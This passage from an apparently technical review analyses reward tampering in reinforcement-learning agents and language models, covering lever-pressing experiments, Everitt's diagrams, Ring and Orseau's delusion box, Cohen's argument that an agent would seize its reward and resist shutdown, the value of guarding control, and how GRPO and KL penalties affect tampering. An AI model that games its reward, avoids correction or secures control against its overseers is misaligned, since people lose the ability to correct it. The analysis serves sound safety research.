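Metoyer then penalised the agent for each press in the normalised DoorKey setting with slow growth. The last column gives the average success rate over all of training.

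| Cost per press | Solved | Presses per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 0.90 |

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected PPO to keep pressing at much higher penalties, and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. All 20 runs solved it, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset.

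The size of the reward from each press helps to explain the change. After a press, an agent whose needs grow by 1/160 per step has to wait about 30 steps before the immediate reward from another press would offset a penalty of 0.1, but only about 10 steps for a penalty of 0.01. The agents that pressed without a penalty did so about every 16 steps, so a penalty of 0.1 would have turned most of their later presses into net losses. The first press of an episode still gives a reward of 0.75, which may be why agents in 7 of the 20 runs kept pressing at least once per episode.

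A price may be harder to impose outside a grid game, since the designer has to recognise tampering in order to charge for it.

### Exploiting the needs without the reset

Some agents without the reset exploited their needs in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This accounts for the lower success rate in the normalised setting with fast growth, where 9 of 20 runs ended this way. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs did, and at 1/160 none did.

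Repeated pick-ups relieved only one of the three needs, while the others rose almost to their maximum. In runs where needs grew by 1/20 per step, agents that did this received a reward from their needs of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, far below the cap. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end. Metoyer had predicted that the behaviour would persist there too, and this prediction was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the experiments did not support.

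### Repeated use without escalation

A simpler world shows the effect of satiety on tampering more clearly. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 1 per step, and one need grows by 1 during each step of work. The drive equals the need, so the agent gains 1 and loses 1, and its observed reward for working is 0. Pressing a lever reduces the need to 0 and gives a reward equal to the need's size before the press, but the agent does no work on that step. The two actions have the following values when γ = 0.9 and the agent acts optimally afterwards.

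| Current need | Value of working | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.41 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 7.12 | 6.77 |
| 2 | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 8.79 | 8.77 |
| 4 | 9.69 | 9.77 |

The agent works for four steps, presses the lever on the fifth, and repeats this forever. Once it has learned these values, its prediction error is zero on every step, whether or not it presses the lever. It leaves the lever because pressing gives no reward when the need is fully satisfied, and it comes back because the need has grown.

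A reward that can be fully satisfied is a better model than boredom for an agent that tampers for a while and then stops. But the agent stops only temporarily, and it can learn this pattern only if it perceives its need.

If the need grew by 4 per step, the best policy would be to press on every second step, and each press would again give a reward of 4. Faster regrowth makes the agent press more often but doesn't make it seek a larger reward. Escalation would require something else to change, such as the set point or the speed at which the need grows.

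Press rates in DoorKey fell during training, the opposite of escalation. In the normalised runs, the share of steps on which agents pressed fell from 25% after 200,000 training steps to 6% by the end with slow growth, and from 71% to 27% with fast growth. A second press straight after the first gives no reward, so the agents may have learned to wait between presses.

Metoyer did not combine the reset with needs that stay satisfied. Only the first press in an episode would then give much reward, so this combination would test whether repeated rewards keep the agent from learning the task. A designer might lose little by choosing such needs, because without the reset, agents whose needs did not grow back first solved DoorKey after a median of 283,000 steps, compared with about 312,000 for agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step.

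## The incentive to tamper and to keep control of the reward

If people might take away an agent's control of its reward, the agent has an incentive to protect that control, even when its reward is already at its maximum. This incentive doesn't depend on prediction error. Most research on it works out what an ideal agent would do and leaves out how the agent learns.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

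Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, which map what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles everything else. Solid arrows mark possible causal effects. Dotted arrows lead into a decision and show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. On a diagram, such an event must lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Normally an action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. If the agent can also alter its reward function, another path runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental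 goal to tamper with its reward function.

They say "may" because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the path is still there but the agent gains nothing by using it.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent has an incentive to tamper because the switch tiles can make both rocks and diamonds give reward. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds at first, and a user in the grid corrects it if the agent walks over the user's tile. Everitt and colleagues count both stepping on a switch tile and walking around the user as tampering.

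These diagrams contain no learning rule, and the diagram for the agent with the lever is the same however many times the agent has pressed it. They therefore can't show whether a particular agent will discover that tampering increases its reward, or whether it will tamper more over time.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

A standard agent tampers because a future step counts for whatever the reward function in force at that step says it is worth. Everitt and colleagues trace an alternative to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Such an agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the predicted outcomes with the reward function it has now. At time k, it maximises

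Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force then. Changing tomorrow's reward function no longer pays, because today's function does the scoring.

However, the agent will still follow tomorrow's reward function once it takes effect, so an agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent any change to the function. In the grid, it avoids the switch tiles and never inflates its reward. But it also avoids the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks, and so it keeps a reward function that is wrong.

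An agent can instead plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. It then has no reason to avoid the user or use the switch tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

Both results depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

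Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally predict changes in the agent's later behaviour, while Q-learning may ignore them. This is because SARSA's update uses the agent's actual next action, while Q-learning's uses the action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose both agents score outcomes by the original rock reward, with γ = 0.9. The direct route passes the user and leads in one step to a square where the best action is worth 10 under that reward. But after the user corrects the reward function, the agent will choose a different action there, worth only 2. A detour around the user takes one step longer but leaves the reward function unchanged.

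| Method | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | Detour |
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | Direct route |

This doesn't make ordinary Q-learning safe from tampering, because Q-learning and SARSA both normally learn from the observed reward. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions can be overridden. They found that one way of extending SARSA to this setting matches Q-learning, while another does not. Knowing that a method learns from the actions it actually takes is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to overrides.

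Another remedy is to have the agent treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward. The agent would then gain nothing by faking the feedback, because faked feedback is not evidence about that reward. Its only reason to influence the user would be to learn more about the reward, although Everitt and colleagues warn that it could do this by interrogating the user by force.

### The delusion box

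An agent can also corrupt the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and the reward function counts them. If the agent uses the same view to find its way, the fake diamonds make this harder because they hide the real world.

Ring and Orseau studied a general version of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent sends it. They considered four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, which weighs every computable world consistent with its experience and plans accordingly. The four agents differ mainly in what they maximise.

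| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Observed reward, between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, as soon as possible | Fakes the observations if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

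The reward-seeker may start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it averages a reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67% for an agent averaging 0.5 and about 91% for one averaging 0.9. An agent that already earns a high reward without tampering may therefore need more evidence before it risks tampering.

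The knowledge-seeker declines to use the box because the box would replace its real inputs with invented data, which it can't use to rule out any more hypotheses about the outside world. Ring and Orseau's argument covers an ideal version of this agent that plans with full knowledge of the environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

A knowledge-seeker can still get stuck on something useless. Ring and Orseau's version prefers inputs that it considered improbable. Aslanides placed two such agents beside a tile that produced random inputs, and both stopped exploring to watch it. Another agent, which valued only changes in its beliefs about the world, ignored the tile. In a separate test, that agent had nothing more to learn under its simple model of the grid once it had found the dispenser. Every action was then worth zero to it, so it wandered at random. The boredom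 argument describes this agent fairly well, because it valued only learning.

Hibbard proposes a different defence, calculating the agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. In the grid with the fake diamonds, an agent that remembers where the real ones are would gain nothing from the fake ones. The defence requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be harmed without any tampering.

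### When the tamperer can be switched off

The box never breaks and nobody can take it away, so Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the code can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The original uses the box to get a reward of 1 on every step, so its reward is 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact. The best policy for maximising reward is therefore also the best policy for surviving.

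This agent is well equipped to protect itself because it has to fake only its reward and can still watch the world for threats. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace everything they observe, so they can't see danger. Ring and Orseau compare this inability to human drug use.

In Aslanides's blue-tile simulation, nothing could take away the reward of about 10¹⁶ once the planning agent had seized it, so the agent had no need to guard it.

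### Cohen's argument, premise by premise

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could come to tamper by reasoning about where its reward comes from. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The argument has six premises:

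1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to do this, because it must find out what each game rewards.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended. "My reward is the number on the box" and "my reward is the number the camera sees" fit its past experience equally well.
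4. Testing is cheap. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.
5. The agent's possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent will tamper. When it tries the piece of paper, its reward matches what the camera sees, so it discards the intended explanation. The designers can't easily correct this by adding a button that means "ignore this reward", because the agent could conclude that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button.

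The last two premises concern what happens afterwards. A far-sighted agent that wrote a high number into the computer's memory would also have to stop anyone who would otherwise shut the computer down the next day. Cohen expects it to then reduce smaller risks, for example by building a comet defence to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food.

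This goes well beyond the older claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". The motive to stay in control could also arise before any tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that foresees the chance to tamper later already has reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people.

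The conclusion depends on all six premises, and Cohen says that some of them can fail. A chess program probably violates the third, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that scores the game. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second. The tabular learner with the lever violates the first, since it has no hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It can still start tampering by accident, but it would not deliberately test a piece of paper.

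### What extra control is worth

A short calculation shows how much a tamperer could gain from greater security. Suppose an agent has set its reward to the maximum of 1. After each step, it loses control with probability p and then gets nothing ever again. The value of its situation is

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The risk of losing control works like extra discounting. With γ = 0.999, V is about 500 if p = 0.001 and about 909 if p = 0.0001. Cutting the risk tenfold adds about 409 to V, although the reward on each step stays at 1.

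This can motivate the agent even if it isn't dissatisfied. Once its estimate has settled at 500, each step on which it keeps control produces a prediction error of about +0.5, and losing control would produce one of about −499. These errors average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. So the agent can seek more and more control while its reward stays constant and its average prediction error is zero.

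The agent gains a little less from keeping control if losing it only means returning to the intended task. If that task gives a reward of 0.1 per step, the same improvement in security adds 368 instead of 409.

How far the agent goes depends on how much reward it must give up for protection. Suppose it receives no reward while it builds a defence, and the old risk continues until the defence is finished. The next table shows how many steps of work each tenfold reduction in risk would justify at γ = 0.999.

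| Risk per step, before and after | Value before and after | Most steps worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.0001 | 500 → 909 | 298 |
| 0.0001 → 0.00001 | 909 → 990 | 77 |
| 0.00001 → 0.000001 | 990 → 999.0 | 8 |
| 0.000001 → 0.0000001 | 999.0 → 999.9 | 0 |

The search for control therefore tapers off if protection reduces reward, because the value can't exceed 1,000. But an agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum may be able to build defences without losing any reward, and even a tiny reduction in risk would then be worthwhile. Cohen similarly argues that people tend to see using energy as a drawback, but that it is unclear how to build that attitude into an agent that only maximises reward.

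A tamperer might still hold back from building defences if doing so were risky. Cohen suggests that an agent almost certain of maximum reward would avoid unfamiliar actions, such as taking apart its own computer, because something could go wrong.

### Short horizons

With γ = 0.9, the same tenfold reduction in risk raises V only from 9.91 to 9.99, and that gain of 0.08 would not justify giving up even one step of reward. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would have no reason to seize lasting control.

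How much an agent values future rewards depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor γ. If each step takes a second, an agent with γ = 0.999 gives a reward three hours away about one fifty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. It would have an incentive to keep its lever for the next quarter of an hour or so, but little incentive to guard against distant threats such as comets. Cohen's example of guarding a reward for a million years requires an agent that discounts far less, or one that maximises its average reward without discounting.

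Cohen has proposed short horizons as a safeguard. The agent and a human operator would share a sealed room, and the agent would care only about rewards it received before the operator left. It could still learn from all its earlier sessions, so a short horizon need not mean little experience. But an agent told to maximise reward for an hour might break the clock that ends the hour. The designers would then have to consider how long breaking the clock takes, which could be much less time than seizing power.

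A short horizon also does little to prevent simple tampering, which increases the agent's return at every discount factor. It mainly removes the agent's incentive to spend time securing the lever.

### Learning about loss by losing

The calculation assumes that the agent knows p. A planner with a good enough model could foresee that people will switch it off, and act before they do. A TD learner has to lose control before it learns how much reward it loses as a result.

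Suppose a tabular agent with γ = 0.999 has pressed its lever for so long without a failure that its value estimate has settled at 1,000. If p = 0.001, the true value is only 500, but the agent hasn't yet experienced a loss of control. It would learn not to guard the lever, because each step spent guarding would forgo one reward with no benefit it has observed. When it does lose control, its prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1,000 = −999, but if the loss is a permanent shutdown, the agent can't act on the updated estimate.

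The agent could learn to guard the lever if someone restored it after each loss or if training consisted of many separate episodes, but it would learn slowly. It needs experience of both the guarded and the unguarded lever to compare them, and ten losses take an average of 10,000 steps at p = 0.001 and 100,000 steps at p = 0.0001. Its table would also need separate entries for the two cases. Otherwise, it would average them and miss the benefit of guarding.

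An agent that has learned to avoid a danger may keep avoiding it after the danger has passed. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. In one imagined world, one action deletes the code for a single step. After enough evidence of this, the agent never tries the action again, so it wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless. A tamperer that learned to guard its lever could likewise keep guarding it long after the threat had gone.

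### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Cohen's argument assumes that the agent uses what it learns about its reward to get more of it. Turner directly challenges this assumption by claiming that reward strengthens habits without becoming the agent's aim. Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* adds a related reason for doubt by describing a "Finders Keepers" effect, which may keep an agent from ever wanting the reward signal itself.

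In the interview, Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes along. A player starting an unfamiliar game has to treat something they observe, such as the score, as evidence of what they should be doing. For a chatbot, the evidence might be a user saying "perfect, that's great". Any such evidence plays the part of reward in the argument, and the agent can interfere with how it observes that evidence. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

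This reply shows that a flexible agent has to pay attention to evidence about its goal, but not that it must want to produce that evidence. A player could use the score to learn what the game demands and still care only about the score it would have earned without cheating, so it would gain nothing by changing the display. Cohen would probably describe this player as an agent with a very strong bias towards the intended explanation, which violates the third premise. In Cohen's terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is the same as one convinced that its reward comes from winning. It is still disputed which kind of agent training tends to produce, and the argument alone can't settle that.

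Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select behaviours only through their actual results. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent on simulated situations and remove habits that fail to maximise reward. That could bring the agent closer to seeking reward itself. This reply doesn't apply to a tabular TD learner, because it has no such model.

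An agent that doesn't care about reward could still try to control it. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The rock-collecting agent that avoids the user has the same motive. So taking over the reward channel isn't enough to show that an agent wants reward. Its next actions are better evidence, because an agent that wants reward would set it to the maximum, while one that is protecting its present goals would try to stop the reward from changing them, even if that meant receiving less of it.

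## Tampering in neural networks and language models during training

The agent with the lever kept its value estimates in a table and learned from the unadjusted reward. Most current agents, including language models, store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, and the training software often adjusts the reward before the network learns from it. TD learning has no equivalent of boredom, and although some of these adjustments resemble getting used to a reward, none makes an agent prefer the intended task to a lever that reliably gives more reward. Some do change how much an agent gains from a larger tampered reward.

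### Baselines, clipping and rescaling

One adjustment subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lowers every value estimate by the same constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For an agent that has pressed the lever for a long time, the average reward is 10 and, with γ = 0.9, the constant is 100. A press now counts as 10 − 10 = 0, and an honest step as 1 − 10 = −9. The press still leads by 9, as it did before the adjustment, and it would lead by 999 if the lever paid 1,000.

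Centering cancels a reward that the agent receives whatever it does. If an agent tampered by adding 1,000 to all its future rewards, the average reward would soon rise by 1,000 too, and the agent would choose between its tasks as before.

Clipping replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to play Atari games, clips every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN counts it as 1. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often, regardless of how large they are.

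With this limit, the lever's reward of 10 counts as 1, the same as honest work, so the agent gains nothing by pressing it. If honest work gave a reward of 1 only on every second step, the agent would prefer the lever again, but it would have no reason to look for a lever that gave 20. An agent that could overwrite the reward after the clipping step would escape the limit.

DQN also clips the prediction error. If we clipped the error but not the reward in the lever example, V would still settle at 100, but it would take about 800 presses to rise from 10 to 90, compared with about 220 without clipping.

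Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues wanted to avoid clipping because it changes the agent's goal. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the target values the network has to learn, and uses them to rescale the targets for training. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions the same in the original units. The agent still values pressing at 100 and an honest step at 91. With one typical setting, no rescaled target can exceed 100 in size, so even a reward of 10¹⁶ would not produce an enormous update.

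Rescaling may therefore help an agent tamper successfully. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) multiplied every reward in a small game called Catch by 1,000. A standard actor-critic agent scored 0.002, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible, while the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that agents without rescaling learned nothing on at least half of the Atari games when rewards were unclipped. An agent that set its reward very high could likewise disrupt its own learning before it formed a habit of tampering. But neither experiment involved tampering, and both enlarged the rewards for every action, whereas a tamperer might enlarge the reward for only one.

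### Advantage normalisation

Many actor-critic methods collect a batch of actions, subtract the batch's average advantage from each action's advantage, and divide by the standard deviation. If half the actions are lever presses and half are honest steps, each press gets +1 and each honest step gets −1, whether the lever's reward is 10 or 1,000. The table compares the lever's lead over honest work under the four adjustments, and its last row uses this evenly split batch.

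| Adjustment | Lead if the lever pays 10 | Lead if it pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-reward baseline | 9 | 999 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running rescaling, in original units | 9 | 999 |
| Advantage normalisation | 2 | 2 |

Clipping and normalisation both remove the benefit of a larger reward here, but they affect escalation differently. An agent with clipped rewards can't distinguish a lever that gives a reward of 10 from one that gives 1,000. With normalisation, if the batch contains both levers, the larger reward gets a positive advantage and the smaller one a negative one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, that can look alike after normalisation. An agent that can raise its reward only slightly may therefore be pushed to do so as strongly as one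 that can raise it a lot.

Normalisation can also keep updates from shrinking once the agent has settled on tampering. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the best one, so that training stops changing the policy. Dividing by a small standard deviation instead turns leftover estimation noise into a large training signal. With the lever, an honest step has a raw advantage of about −9 however rare it is. After normalisation, its advantage is about −10 if one step in a hundred is honest, and −100 if one step in ten thousand is. If a batch contains only presses, normalisation amplifies the noise in the estimates, and the policy may drift even though the agent has nothing left to learn about the lever.

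*Satisfied, Not Solving* tests how normalisation affects a related exploit, repeated key pick-ups. Metoyer predicted that larger bonuses would make the exploit more common and that normalisation would remove the effect of their size. Instead, the exploit appeared in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation and in none of 60 without it, at any of three bonus sizes. Normalisation probably enlarged a signal that was otherwise too weak to matter. Normalisation wasn't always necessary, though, since all 20 agents without it exploited a different bonus that had no cap.

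### Eight responses to one prompt

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO has no learned value function and therefore no TD error. The group's average replaces the agent's expectation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a response is reinforced if it is better than the others for that prompt, not merely if its reward is high.

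Suppose the model writes eight responses. One tampers and gets a reward of 1, and the other seven are honest and get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the tampering response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65 and each honest response has about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) If a fraction p of the responses tamper, the formulas in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) give an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a tampering response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an honest one.

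| Tampering responses | Advantage of each | Advantage of each honest response | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Tampering reinforces itself at first, because each update makes tampering more likely in the next group. The overall push towards it is strongest when half the group tampers. When the whole group tampers, training neither strengthens nor weakens the behaviour. If an honest response appears, its advantage of −2.65 pushes the model back towards tampering. The lever followed the same pattern, except that V took hundreds of presses to catch up with the reward, while the group's average adjusts immediately.

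Whether tampering begins to grow depends on luck. If the model tampers in 0.1% of its responses, only about one group in 125 contains a tampering response. The other groups contain only honest responses with equal rewards, so they make tampering neither more nor less likely.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied what happens when every response already earns the maximum reward, although their models earned it through correct answers, not tampering. They used GRPO to train two language models only on maths problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. The smaller model's average score on a set of tests rose from 28.2 to 28.9, and the larger model's rose from 35.8 to 38.7. The smaller model almost stopped learning, but the larger one learned more, perhaps because it still made occasional mistakes that training could correct.

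Yang and colleagues raised the scores further, to 31.5 and 41.2, by adding two deliberately wrong answers to each group. The same technique could restart the reinforcement of tampering. If every response tampered and a developer added responses with a reward of 0, some of the added responses might well be honest, and the update would make the model less likely to produce them.

### A larger tampered reward in a mixed group

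In practice, some honest responses succeed. Suppose three of the seven honest responses are correct and get a reward of 1, the other four are wrong and get 0, and the tampering response sets its own reward.

| Tampered reward | Tampering response | Correct honest response | Wrong honest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | +2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| 1,000 | +2.65 | −0.376 | −0.379 |

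The tampering response's advantage increases a lot when its reward rises from 1 to 10, but hardly at all when it rises further to 1,000, because no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65. The correct honest answers now have a negative advantage, and at 1,000 it is almost the same as that of the wrong answers, so the model learns almost nothing about the task from that group.

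Normalising rewards within a group can favour honest work even when tampering earns more on average. With only two responses per group, normalisation keeps the sign of the difference in reward but not its size, as *GradAlign* (2026) points out. Suppose honest work always earns a reward of 1, while tampering earns 10 in 40% of attempts and 0 in the rest. Tampering averages 4, but it earns less than honest work in 60% of pairs that contain one of each, so training moves the model towards honest work. Unreliable tampering may therefore fail to spread.

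The zero in the last row of the earlier table depends on the reward having a ceiling. If seven of eight tampering responses set the reward to 10 and the eighth sets it to 10.1, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65. Training would keep favouring slightly higher settings as long as the model could find them. Learning that had stopped would also resume if the rewards included another score, such as one for style, because small differences in that score would then determine the advantages.

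### The penalty for leaving the original model

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

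Suppose the original model tampers in 0.1% of its responses, tampering pays 1 more than honesty, and β is 0.1. The multiplier for tampering is exp(10), or about 22,026. The optimum therefore tampers with probability

0.001 × 22,026 / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 0.957,

or about 96% of the time. Other weights give very different results.

| Penalty weight β | Tampering at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
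| 0.43 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

The size of the tampered reward matters in this formula, unlike under normalisation. Halving the reward gap has the same effect as doubling β, so a gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1 would lead to tampering only 13% of the time. The starting rate matters too. If the original model tampered once in a million responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would tamper about 2% of the time.

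A heavier penalty would limit skill as well as tampering. A weight of 0.43 would keep tampering to 1%, but it would also keep the model from using a correct method more than 1% of the time if that method started at 0.1% and received the same reward. The penalty helps most after someone repairs the reward. If tampering no longer received more reward than honesty, the multiplier would be 1 for both and the optimal tampering rate would return to 0.1%. Without the penalty, training on a group of equally rewarded responses would not move the model back.

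GRPO's normalisation weakens the penalty relative to the reward. It divides the reward gap by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 counts as at least 2. By Mroueh's formula, the same starting rate and β of 0.1 then lead to tampering in more than 99.99% of responses. This calculation assumes that each round of training reaches its exact optimum, which real training doesn't do.

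*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward pulls a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pull, so developers have to tune it carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the model can't represent the ideal policy, a small penalty weight trains it to give ever fewer of the rewarded responses. A model that tampers might therefore end up repeating one method, even if it originally knew several that worked equally well.

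### When value learning breaks down

GRPO has no learned value function that could diverge, but deep Q-learning and many actor-critic methods do. A table can change one estimate without affecting the others. A network can't, and this can make its values grow without any tampering at all. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, describe the danger of combining three features:

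- The agent bootstraps, which means that it learns one estimate from another.
- It learns off-policy, from actions that its present policy wouldn't choose as often.
- It uses function approximation, such as a neural network, so that changing one estimate changes others.

A simple example has two states and no rewards, so the true values are zero. The agent estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w, where w is the only number it can adjust. If the agent updates only the first state, using the second as its target, the error is γ × 2w − w. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.8w, so each update makes w larger. At a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, from 1 to about 2,200 after a hundred updates. The agent would correct w if it visited the second state often enough, but off-policy data may include too few visits.

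Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues then tested variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. With rewards clipped to 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100, the return an agent would get by tampering to hold its reward at the maximum forever. Plain Q-learning produced estimates above that limit in 61% of runs. The estimates often climbed past a million but then usually fell back below 100, and they never became infinite. Computing the targets with a separate, less frequently updated copy of the network made estimates above 100 much rarer.

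Unlike the runaway values in Redish's model of cocaine, these come from an ordinary prediction error with no minimum value, and learning can eventually correct them. Someone who saw an agent's values rise sharply after it began tampering would need to rule out this kind of instability before concluding that the agent had gained control of its prediction error.

A network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. The experiment most relevant to tampering is in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024). A network first learned to match images with random numbers plus a fixed constant, then had to learn new numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the network learned afterwards, even though the numbers had not changed during the first stage. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests two reasons. Networks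 tend to spread the constant across their weights instead of storing it in the part meant for constants, and large errors cause large updates that can make the weights grow quickly.

An agent that has controlled its reward for a long time is in a similar situation. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose lever always pays 10 learns a value near 1,000, while an honest agent learns one near 100. If someone later disconnected the lever, the tamperer's network might be slow to relearn its task. It might also be slow to lower its estimate for the lever, and so keep pressing it for longer. Centering the rewards should reduce this danger because it removes the constant that the average reward adds to every value. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering improved average reward on simulated robot tasks by 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm, but its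 agents were not tampering with their rewards.

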